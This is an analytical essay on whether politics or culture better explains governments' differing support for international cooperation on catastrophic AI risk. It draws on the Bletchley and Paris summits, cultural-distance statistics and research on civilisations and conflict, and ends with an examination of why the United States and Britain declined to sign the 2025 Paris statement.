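# Political and cultural explanations of why governments disagree about catastrophic AI risk

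## The claim and the terms it uses

Governments differ in how far they will work together to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a disaster. The outcomes of two international summits are hard to explain by culture, and in particular by a divide between Eastern and Western values, though academics and officials often explain the differences this way. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, China, the United States and Britain all agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. In Paris, in February 2025, China signed another statement on AI, as did France, Germany, Japan and India, but the United States and Britain are not among the sixty signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists.

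That line does not run between East and West. Fifteen months is also a very short time for a people's moral outlook to change. Both countries that dropped out had changed governments in that time, while China had not. Three countries and two texts prove little, and the Paris text covered much more than safety, but the episode is a reason to take a rival explanation seriously.

The rival claim is that a country's support for cooperation against catastrophic AI risk follows politics more closely than it follows the moral tradition of its people. The three proposed political causes are a change of government, rivalry with other powers, and the interests of the country's AI industry. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives American examples of each. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Both administrations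 treated AI as a contest with China. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing a Californian safety bill, arguing that the bill would help China take the lead.

The claim is that politics explains more of the variation between governments than moral traditions do. Someone who holds it can still accept that moral traditions differ and that they influence policy.

### What the terms mean

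Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of very large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as a biological or cyber attack that AI has made easier, or a loss of human control over AI systems. California's September 2025 law on large AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Some writers on AI have in mind human extinction, which is far above this threshold. A government can take harm on the scale of California's threshold seriously and still think extinction fanciful, so when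 an official dismisses talk of catastrophe, it matters which one the official means.

A cultural explanation attributes a country's position on catastrophic AI risk to values and beliefs that its people share and that change slowly. These include moral traditions, which are teachings about right and wrong that a people hands down over generations. Confucianism is one example, and utilitarianism, which judges acts by whether they bring the greatest good to the greatest number, is another. A political explanation attributes the country's position to who governs, its rivals, or the interests of its industry.

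Support for cooperation means what a government does with others to address the risk. It has four steps, each committing the government to more than the one before.

1. **Acknowledging the risk.** Loss-of-control risk assessment has a section of its own in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
2. **Signing a statement.** Bletchley is the obvious case, though the word in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is that countries "agreed to" the declaration. The understanding between the United States and China of November 2024 that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites as cooperation between rivals, also belongs here, since it is a promise without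 a treaty behind it.
3. **Funding a joint body.** The closest example is the expert body behind a regular scientific assessment that the Bletchley nations mandated. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union as having each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Nominating an expert is much cheaper than paying for staff, so a seat on the panel puts a country only at the foot of this step.
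4. **Accepting a binding duty.** No treaty binds the United States and China on catastrophic AI risk. The European Union comes nearest to an example, because its AI Act places duties about large-scale risks on the developers of the most capable models in 27 countries at once.

California's law does not count because its duties, though binding, are not owed to any other government. It requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A signature on an international statement counts only as far as the statement concerns catastrophic AI risk. The Paris text includes praise for the Bletchley summit but never uses the word "catastrophic", so China's signature is weaker evidence of support than it looks, and the American and British refusals to sign are weaker evidence of a lack of support.

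### Irreconcilable values, or misunderstanding?

The political claim opposes the view that East and West hold values about AI that no negotiation can reconcile. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then director of policy planning at the US State Department, gave a blunt version of the underlying idea, about China in general, when she spoke of "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology".

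Academic versions of the claim are milder. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports an account in which Western technology grew out of British utilitarianism and a wish to control the environment, while Japan values group solidarity, and China takes respect for administrative guidance from Confucianism and an ideal of harmony with nature from Taoism. In *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, Frimpong (2024) reviewed 150 studies and listed existential risk among the worries of Western countries. He says surveillance prompts less public debate in China because of "political and cultural attitudes towards state intervention".

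Neither work shows that the differences are irreconcilable, which is the step that most needs an argument. It is also hard to tell which policies would follow from these traditions. A utilitarian might favor developing AI quickly for its benefits, or slowing down because a catastrophe would harm so many people. Respect for administrative guidance could lead to strict safety rules, or to rapid development if the state wants it. Frimpong's phrase combines politics and culture, but elsewhere in the review he attributes weaker Chinese concern about privacy to the political system alone. One-party rule makes the two explanations harder to separate because it is political but changes about as slowly as a culture does.

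In 2020, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, a team from Cambridge and Beijing, argued against the irreconcilable-values view. They drew on a workshop held the year before with British, Chinese and Japanese scholars. In their summary for CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, they described the view as a belief in "fundamental and irresolvable differences" between the regions' priorities and values. They argued that people usually underestimate how much misunderstanding, relative to fundamental disagreement, undermines trust between cultures.

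They began with mistrust, which they considered one of the biggest barriers to cooperation. They traced it to a history of political tension, which feeds the idea that AI is a race, and to a perception that the two sides' philosophical traditions cannot be reconciled. They then tried to show how much of that perception rests on error. In 2019 the Chinese authorities banned 100 apps for breaching data privacy, though Western commentators assumed that China cares little about it. Europe and the United States also differ considerably from each other on privacy. China's social credit system was a patchwork of separate platforms, but many took it for a single score attached to every citizen. The stated goal in China's 2017 national AI plan was to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Some English versions had "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, formerly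 executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese government had announced it would dominate the industry by 2030. Such errors persist because few Western researchers read Chinese, although Chinese researchers usually read English.

According to the paper, deep disagreements over the relation between individual, society and state, and over how closely the civil and military sectors should mix, are likely to remain even after misunderstandings are cleared up. But it argues that cooperation does not require agreement about every use of AI, so the task is to find the areas where common rules are essential. People can also agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it. This idea comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls it an incompletely theorized agreement, and from John Rawls's notion of an overlapping consensus. The paper gives the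 example of human rights, where Buddhism seems to support the same norms as most Western philosophy despite giving the individual human a much smaller place in the cosmos.

One objection is that rules with so many different justifications will be thin or fragile. The authors replied that having several independent justifications makes a norm sturdier. Another objection is that powerful states and companies have little incentive to cooperate, whatever scholars agree on. The authors answered with precedents, such as the arms control experts who gave Washington and Moscow a common understanding of the nuclear problem during the Cold War. They also cited the Google employees who protested before the company decided not to renew a Pentagon contract.

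The examples of misunderstanding are each convincing, but "more than is supposed" is a comparison, and nobody has measured either side of it. Later work supports the milder point that official positions overlap. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui and Richardson, 2025) compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents in the original languages and finds strong or moderate overlap on matters such as system reliability and algorithmic transparency. However, a government can publish the same principles as its rival and then decline to do anything jointly. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, one of the 2020 paper's own examples, has a similar weakness. It was reached without consensus on fundamental ethics, as the paper says, but no state that possesses nuclear weapons has joined it.

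If misunderstanding were the main obstacle, better information should remove it, so the 2020 paper recommended translations, exchange programmes for young researchers and conferences that move between continents. The political claim goes further. It is that even governments that understood each other perfectly would disagree whenever their rivals, their industries or the people in office gave them reason to. For example, a language barrier does not explain why Britain and the United States stayed out of the Paris statement. The 2020 paper acknowledged that power relations and political tensions needed more research than it had given them, so the political claim fills a gap in its argument rather than contradicting it.

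ÓhÉigeartaigh has since moved in this direction. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, he told Gabbott, "If there is a race, it's between U.S. tech companies." He also co-wrote the forthcoming paper behind the Transformer article, which traces how technology firms used the race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. A misreading of China will probably persist despite good translations if someone makes money from it.

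### Values, probabilities and remedies

When two governments take different positions on catastrophic AI risk, three separate disagreements could lie behind it. Their peoples may value survival differently. The governments may judge the probability of disaster differently. Or they may agree on both and reject each other's remedy. A piece of simple arithmetic helps to keep these apart. Suppose that a joint measure would remove a share r of the risk. A government that weighed the matter coldly would support it when

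p × r × V > C

where p is the probability it gives to a catastrophe, V is how bad it thinks the catastrophe would be, and C is what the measure costs it in revenue, freedom of action or lead over a rival. No cabinet does this sum, but it shows what would follow from each kind of disagreement. Take two governments with the same values and the same estimates, and some invented numbers: V is 1,000, p is 2% and r is one half, so the measure is worth 10 to each. One of them hosts frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and stands to lose 15. It refuses. The other hosts none, stands to lose 2, and signs.

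The irreconcilable-values view depends on differences in V, at least where catastrophe is concerned, and these are the hardest differences to find. The traditions in the cultural literature differ over privacy, harmony and the authority of the state, but none is indifferent to mass death. The 2020 paper describes safety and security as fundamental to human cultures everywhere, and suggests that agreements to avoid threats to them might therefore be an easier place to start. Frimpong lists existential risk as a Western worry, but people who do not share that worry may simply think the risk is unlikely.

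Estimates of p vary even within a single country. Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration grew concerned about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and thought it might come soon. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". A change in Americans' moral tradition does not explain this difference. Methods for judging the danger may be converging between countries. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have come closer to American and British ones, although Chinese laboratories in general had not yet adopted such tests systematically.

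Governments can agree about the risk and still disagree about remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so a government could accept all its findings and still oppose every proposal for joint action. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. He was objecting to who writes the rules, and someone who thought the danger very great could share that objection. Britain's stated reasons for staying out of the Paris statement, reported in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* as national security and "global governance", are of the same type. A refusal to sign could reflect a low p, a high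 C or doubt that the measure would work, so anyone who reads it as a sign of different values has settled on V without checking the other terms.

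## How to tell a political cause from a cultural one

Outsiders can observe which position a government took and when, but not how likely or how bad its cabinet thinks a catastrophe would be. Political and cultural causes should produce different patterns in that record, because political causes can change within a year or two, faster than cultural ones usually do.

### Timing

A cause that stays the same cannot by itself explain an effect that changes, though it may contribute in combination with something that did change. To apply this to a government, an analyst can find the date its position changed and list what else changed shortly before. It also helps to look at countries where the suspected cause was absent over the same period. If they changed position too, the likely cause is something that reached all of them, such as a new text or new evidence about the danger.

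By this test, the British and American refusals in Paris suggest a political cause, because both governments had changed since Bletchley. But the text they were asked to sign had changed too, which could also explain the refusals.

*Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts* (Bove and Gokmen, 2017) describes cultural variables as "slow-moving" but criticises earlier researchers for treating a country's identity as immutable. Its evidence is the growth of the world's migrant population over forty years, from 92 million in 1960 to 165 million in 2000.

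Culture changes slowly, but it could still contribute to a quick reversal in at least two ways. First, elections have thresholds, so a government can lose power in a single election when the share of voters holding some value drifts from 49% to 51%. A steady drift crosses the threshold only once, so this would not explain a position that flips back at the next election. Second, a fixed trait can produce a different response in a new situation. A people that has always disliked foreign rules might accept a vague declaration but reject a detailed one. A quick reversal therefore rules out culture only as the sole cause. When a country's position never changes, timing can't help distinguish political causes from cultural ones.

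Other risks have a longer regulatory record. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel compared European and American rules on food, air pollution, chemicals and consumer products over about fifty years. The American rules were usually stricter until around 1990, and the European rules were usually stricter after that. People often say that Europeans are more cautious than Americans about new technology, but a long-standing cultural difference would not easily explain this reversal.

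Vogel's own explanation has three parts. Public demand for protection rose in Europe after failures such as mad cow disease. Officeholders' preferences changed, and American Republicans in particular became more opposed to new regulation. Officials also came to judge evidence differently. The European Union adopted a precautionary principle, which allows regulation before the science is settled, while American officials relied more on formal assessments of risk and cost. Only the change in officeholders' preferences is plainly political. Public alarm is a shared belief, but it rose too fast to count as culture if culture must, by definition, change slowly.

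Vogel worked from prominent cases, which may be unusual. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a larger comparison edited by Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers, James Hammitt and Peter Sand, includes a quantitative study designed to avoid this problem. Its researchers listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference in average strictness across all the risks. The balance shifted modestly towards European strictness from about 1990, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change in which side was stricter. The two sides also worried about different risks. For example, Europe was stricter on hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about keeping mad cow disease out of donated blood.

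Vogel's reversal therefore looks real but smaller than his cases suggest. Both books raise problems for the idea of a cautious Europe and a daring America. Vogel's shows that the stricter side changed, and the other found hardly any average gap between the two. Neither is as strong evidence as a reversal within two years would be, because three decades is long enough for one generation to replace another and for values to change.

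### Matched pairs

Another approach is to compare two countries with similar cultures but different politics. If they take different positions, a cultural difference is unlikely to be the reason. One can also compare two countries with very different cultures that take the same position. This comparison is weaker evidence because it shows that the cultural gap did not prevent agreement, but does not show what produced it.

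All of this depends on knowing which countries are culturally close, which people usually judge by impression. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) measured cultural distance by adapting a statistic that geneticists use to measure how separate two populations are. In place of genes, they used answers to the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples in many countries about their beliefs, values and habits. Their data covered 170,247 people in 80 countries, surveyed between 2005 and 2014.

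For any one question and any two countries, the distance is

distance = (H_T − H_W) / H_T

where H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from both countries pooled together give different answers, and H_W is the chance that two people from the same country do. The overall distance is the average across all the questions. It is 0 if the two countries answer identically, and 1 if each country is unanimous and they disagree about everything. Suppose that two thirds of the people in one country answer yes to a question and only one third in the other do. Two people from the pooled population will disagree 50% of the time and two compatriots about 44% of the time, so the distance is 0.11.

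These are the distances from the United States for five countries. To make the scale easier to read, the last column converts each distance into the gap in "yes" answers that would produce it on a yes-or-no question that divides the pooled population evenly.

| Country | Distance from the United States | 95% confidence interval | Distance from China | Equivalent gap with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
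| Canada | 0.026 | 0.025–0.028 | 0.135 | 16 points |
| Australia | 0.035 | 0.033–0.039 | 0.131 | 19 points |
| Britain | 0.046 | 0.043–0.051 | 0.172 | 21 points |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.112–0.119 | 0.118 | 34 points |
| China | 0.150 | 0.146–0.155 | – | 39 points |

The English-speaking countries are close together and far from China, as expected, but the rest of the list fits an East–West divide badly. Japan is about as far from China as from the United States. Singapore, at 0.038, is closer to the United States than Britain is, and Norway, at 0.124, is further away than Japan. Two countries at the same distance from the United States can also be very different from each other. Sweden and Colombia are both a little over 0.1 from the United States but 0.261 from each other, so the distance between the two countries in a matched pair has to be measured directly.

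Canada is culturally the closest of all the countries to the United States, but it signed the text in Paris and the United States did not. China signed the same text, although on this (non-linear) scale it is more than five times as far from Canada as the United States is. Those two pairs favour the political claim. The pair of Britain and the United States does not, because they are culturally close and neither signed.

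The measure itself holds up well when questions are missing. After dropping half of them at random, Muthukrishna and colleagues still got distances from the United States that correlated at 0.95 with the originals, and distances from China that correlated at 0.87. It has other weaknesses for this purpose:

- Many of the questions concern matters such as family, religion and work. Two countries could be far apart because one goes to church more, which may have no bearing on AI.
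- Some answers probably reflect the political system people live under. The paper gives as an example of a cultural trait whether someone's priority is order in the nation or freedom of speech. Part of the "cultural" distance between China and the United States may therefore be political.
- A national average describes some countries better than others. The average distance between regions is 0.01 in the United States but 0.11 in India, which is nearly the distance between the United States and Japan.
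- The measure is a poor guide to change, because it pools several years of answers. A later reanalysis, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, used survey rounds going back to 1981.

A more general problem is that researchers can choose which countries to compare. Eighty countries make 3,160 pairs, and anyone with a thesis can find a few that support it. Researchers can avoid this by using every pair for which data exist.

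### Whether civilisations predict conflict

Political scientists have separated political causes from cultural ones in the study of armed conflict. In the 1990s Samuel Huntington argued that after the Cold War the main conflicts would be between civilisations, which he defined largely by religion. If he was right, two states from different civilisations should fight more often than two states from the same one.

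A fair test of whether a cause is political or cultural has to allow for geography and many other factors, because raw counts can mislead. In the draft paper *Clash of Civilizations*, Gokmen (2011) sorted the world's states into 15,931 pairs, 82% of which were made up of states from different civilisations. Those pairs accounted for only 64% of the conflicts between 1816 and 2001. States of the same civilisation therefore fought each other more than their share of the pairs would suggest, but neighbours have more opportunity to fight and are often of the same civilisation.

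Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000), in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, ran such a test for the years 1950 to 1992. They tried to predict which pairs of states would get into militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. They compared Huntington's eight civilisations with two groups of political and economic causes: those that realists emphasise (shared borders, alliances and relative power) and those that liberals emphasise (whether both states were democracies and how far their economies depended on each other).

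The political and economic causes explained the disputes much better. After allowing for them, states from different civilisations were no more likely to clash than other states. An article in The Fountain, citing a book that Russett and Oneal published the following year, puts the extra risk at 12%, with a significance level of 0.30. If civilisation made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. Disputes were significantly rarer only within the West. Disputes across civilisational lines also became less common as the Cold War waned, the reverse of what Huntington expected.

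Huntington (2000), in *Try Again*, replied that Russett and his co-authors had tested the wrong period, because the Cold War took up well over 90% of the years they studied and his thesis was about what came after it. This is a good objection, and it also weakens other results that people might cite against him. For example, Henderson and Tucker (2001), in *Clear and Present Strangers*, found no significant link between civilisation and the outbreak of war from 1946 to 1988, but Huntington had not predicted one for those years. According to The Fountain, Russett and his co-authors answered that Huntington had himself used many disputes from before the end of the Cold War as evidence.

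Oneal and Russett (2004), in *À la recherche de la paix dans un monde d'après-guerre froide*, extended the record to 2001, with more than 460,000 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year. They again found that knowing whether two states belonged to different civilisations did not improve their predictions of conflict. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006) found that violence was, if anything, more likely within civilisations than between them.

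The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Bove and Gokmen, who objected that civilisation is a yes-or-no label for something that comes in degrees. They studied disputes from 1950 to 2000 using five graded measures of cultural distance instead, two based on language and three on values. In their main analysis, culturally distant states fought more on all five measures. The result was statistically significant on four, though only weakly on two of those.

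The size of the effect varied widely with the measure of values used. On average, a pair of states had a 0.66% chance of a dispute in a given year. An increase of one unit (roughly one standard deviation) on their best-known measure raised that chance by about 14%, to 0.75%. Their measure from the World Values Survey gave a rise of 129%, but they advise caution about it, and it covered only 4,568 observations, compared with 83,409 for the other measures of values. Cultural distance had no effect on whether a dispute escalated once it had begun.

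Political causes predict armed disputes better than membership of a civilisation does, but a finer measure of culture probably adds some predictive power. It is uncertain how far this result applies to AI, though the study design applies better than the result does. Two states can go a century without fighting and never cooperate on anything, so the causes of peace may differ from the causes of joint action against a shared risk.

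### Splitting the variation

Pairs show how countries compare with each other, and timing shows how one country changes. A formula combines the two. Suppose that n countries each take a position on m occasions, and let y(i,j) be the score of country i on occasion j. Then

total variance = between-country variance + within-country variance

or, written out,

(1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [y(i,j) − ȳ]² = (1/n) Σᵢ [ȳᵢ − ȳ]² + (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [y(i,j) − ȳᵢ]²

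where ȳᵢ is a country's own average and ȳ is the average of all the scores. The between-country part measures how far the countries' averages lie from one another. The within-country part measures how far each country strays from its own average. (The measure of cultural distance rests on the same idea, with people's answers in place of governments' positions.)

In an invented example, two countries are scored on four occasions by the four steps of support for cooperation, from 1 for acknowledging the risk to 4 for accepting a binding duty. Country A funds a joint body on the first two occasions, then changes government and only acknowledges the risk on the last two, so it scores 3, 3, 1, 1. Country B scores 1 every time. Their averages are 2 and 1, and the overall average is 1.5. The variance is 0.25 between countries and 0.5 within them, for a total of 0.75, so one third of the variation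 is between the countries and two thirds is within them.

The between-country share, here one third, is the most that a fixed culture could explain by itself. The true figure could be zero, because some political facts, such as China's one-party rule, are just as fixed and count towards the same share as Confucianism and utilitarianism. Similarly, the United States has been a great power throughout the history of AI policy and has hosted frontier developers for as long as there have been any.

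Politics accounts for at most part of the within-country share, because some of it comes from differences between the occasions. If one declaration is vague and the next is demanding, many countries will sign the first and not the second, without any change of government. A researcher can remove part of this effect by subtracting the average score on each occasion, which leaves only the changes specific to each country. Those changes still include national accidents, new scientific advice and noise, such as a minister missing a meeting.

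Both shares also depend on the sample. A record covering two or three years includes few changes of government, so it will tend to understate the within-country share. A record limited to countries that attend AI summits leaves out those that never took an interest, so it probably understates the between-country share. Signatures on AI declarations since 2023 have both problems. A country with only one recorded position has no within-country variance, however much its politics change.

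### Which explanation to try first

Some differences between governments fit both a political and a cultural explanation, so the order in which one tries them matters. In *A Cause in Search of Its Effect, or What Does Political Culture Explain?* (1979), the political scientists David Elkins and Richard Simeon proposed turning to culture only after trying structural explanations, which rest on institutions and people's circumstances. They saw political culture as a set of shared assumptions that narrows the options people consider, and so rarely determines a particular choice directly.

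A good reason for the rule is that election dates, alliances and the locations of AI companies are matters of record, while researchers often infer a culture from the behaviour they want to explain. For example, it is circular to say that a country refuses to sign an agreement because its people value independence if the only evidence that they value independence is the refusal.

The objection is that the rule favours politics from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that political facts alone would explain 50% of the variation in governments' positions, cultural distance alone would explain 40%, and the two together explain 60%. Testing politics first credits it with 50% and leaves 10% for culture, while testing culture first credits it with 40% and leaves 20% for politics. The other 30 percentage points could be credited to either, but under the rule they all go to politics.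 There is also always another structural explanation to try, so cultural explanations might never be tested.

Research on civilisations and conflict shows how this could happen. Russett and colleagues controlled for alliances before they tested the effect of civilisation, but they also found that civilisations help to predict who allies with whom. If culture affects alliances and alliances affect conflict, controlling for alliances removes part of culture's effect from the estimate. They checked for such indirect effects and found that civilisation had little influence on political institutions or trade. But Bove and Gokmen also controlled for alliances, democracy and many other causes, and cultural distance still made a difference. A cultural explanation can therefore pass Elkins and Simeon's test, and it deserves more credit when it does.

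A fairer practice is to try both orders and report the overlap separately. Adding countries where culture and politics would lead to different positions may then shrink the overlap. South Korea is a promising case because it is a democracy and an American ally, but on the survey measure it is closer to China (0.073) than to the United States (0.092). If its positions on AI risk changed along with American positions rather than Chinese ones, culture would be a poor explanation of them.

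## Why the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement

The AI Action Summit, which France and India chaired together in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, ended with a short statement that places no legal duty on anyone. It has six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
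- uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- more international cooperation on governance

"Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the statement's second priority. The practical steps are a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which roughly means whether people can trust what they read and see. The text does not address weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. As Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary*, it also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which had come out only a week earlier.

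This fit the rest of the summit. France had widened the series beyond safety to include innovation and investment. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who was there, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that experts had to present their work on emerging security threats in hotels around the city. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

### Who signed

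Press reports give either 60 or 61 signatories and often call them all countries. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 names: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency's version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered entries. It lists Estonia twice, leaves out Cambodia, and adds bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face.

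Sources use the figure of 61 in two ways. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs together, one more than the Canadian list. Climate Action counts 61 countries plus the two blocs. Late signatures could explain either count, because the French presidency kept the statement open for some hours after the summit. But neither list names more than 58 states, so 58 is the safest count.

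Those 58 signatures represent far fewer than 58 separate decisions. The signatories include all 27 members of the European Union, which had already voted unanimously on 6 February for the Commission to endorse the text on the Union's behalf, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

### The American refusal

The United States published no formal reason for not signing. The nearest thing to an official explanation is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February, his first abroad in that office. TVC News quotes him as saying he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety", but to talk about AI opportunity.

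Vance said that American AI should remain the world's gold standard, that governments should not regulate the industry excessively, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that American AI must not become a tool of authoritarian censorship, according to Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a report in The Times. He attacked European laws on privacy and online content, and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its companies. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes while the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

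The speech does not fully explain the refusal, because most of what Vance attacked was European law, and the statement proposes no regulation. He and the signatories agreed on some points. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green note in *The Paris AI Summit* that he wanted AI to raise wages and create jobs instead of replacing workers, which is close to the statement's priority on work. His suspicion of dominant technology companies also fits the statement's priority on market concentration.

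Anonymous accounts of the negotiations are more specific. An official from a signatory country who was present told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to the copy of the newspaper's report in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The Times reported that the United States had pushed to remove language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites another Times report that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations.

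The objection to multilateralism is the best-supported explanation, because American officials later stated it openly. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams.

An earlier version helps to test the other reports. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to EU governments on 7 February, three days before the summit. It already contained the passages on inclusion, sustainability, the United Nations and international governance, all of which stayed in the final statement. It did not mention existential risk. American negotiators may have secured that omission earlier, but France had its own reasons for leaving the subject out. Either way, the text that the United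 States declined to sign did not dwell on catastrophe.

The objection to the word "inclusive" is a disagreement about values, but it is weak evidence for a cultural explanation, because in May 2024 the United States had endorsed a declaration in Seoul whose title called for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. Americans disagree among themselves about such language, and the election of November 2024 brought in a government that objected to it.

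### The British refusal

A spokesman said the British government agreed with much of the statement but did not sign because it felt the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) has the fullest account of these reasons from that day.

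Both complaints are fair. The signatories listed about a dozen international forums and initiatives and asked them to avoid duplication, but did not say which should do what. The word "security" does not appear in the statement. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, but the signatories could still have included a paragraph on criminals or hostile states who misuse civilian systems.

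Whether these faults justified a refusal is harder to judge. The Bletchley declaration, from a summit Britain had hosted, was not much more practical about governance. A government with doubts could also sign and record them. Italy voted for the statement but entered a reservation about joining the public-interest platform, because it thought there was too little information about it.

A person close to the British government told the Financial Times that Britain did not sign because the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of the official complaint that the text did too little. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement.

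Members of the House of Lords had the same difficulty. On 29 April, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain was "going backwards" after Bletchley and Seoul (Hansard, 2025). The science minister, Lord Vallance, said it was not and pointed to the work of the government's AI Security Institute. Baroness Kramer then asked which words the government had wanted removed, and Vallance offered to write to her with the details. In July, the Conservative Earl of Effingham asked again why Britain had refused to sign (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The minister Twycross (2025) replied by letter, repeating the February explanation almost word for word without identifying any phrase the government had objected to.

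### Whether Britain followed Washington

Many people suspected that Britain had simply followed the United States. Downing Street denied it, saying, "This isn't about the US." The timing is better evidence than the denial, which is weak evidence either way because a government would issue it whether or not it was true.

Press reports place Britain's decision within about a day. On Monday 10 February, after the American objections had become public, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain "was in negotiations" over the text. He called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Early on Tuesday afternoon, Downing Street would not comment on discussions it called "live", LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported. By five o'clock it was defending the refusal. Ministers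 may have decided earlier without saying so, but these reports do not show that Britain had decided before it knew of the American objections.

Britain had gained little from the negotiations. The minister Feryal Clark later wrote, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it had "worked hard to agree text". Yet between 7 February and the final version only one sentence changed, apart from two new footnotes and the number of countries taking part. A claim to have worked towards a map of existing AI governance became only an acknowledgement of discussions in other forums, which moved the text further from the practical clarity Britain may have wanted.

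On the Tuesday, Keir Starmer's spokesperson said that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". This is hard to believe, because a cabinet minister had answered questions on the subject the day before. *AI summit in Paris*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, cites reports that London saw little point in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation and did not want to oppose the United States. Britain also had an economic motive, since Trump was imposing steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect it, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately.

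Other evidence suggests that Britain did not share the American objections and was not intent on pleasing the Trump administration. At the summit it signed separate texts on cybersecurity, AI's effect on the workforce, and sustainability, a subject Washington reportedly wanted kept out of the statement. That same Monday, Kyle said that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington and would go ahead with compulsory testing of AI models, including American companies' models.

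The two governments have continued to differ about international institutions. In June 2026, four months after Kratsios spoke in New Delhi, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was working on AI through the summit series, the G7 and the United Nations, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls the idea that Britain was aligning itself with Washington an "undeniably convenient narrative" and looks for causes in British politics. On 13 January, a month before the summit, the Labour government had published a plan to use AI to drive economic growth, and it was delaying a promised bill to regulate AI. Tasioulas and his co-authors think that alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's both played a part.

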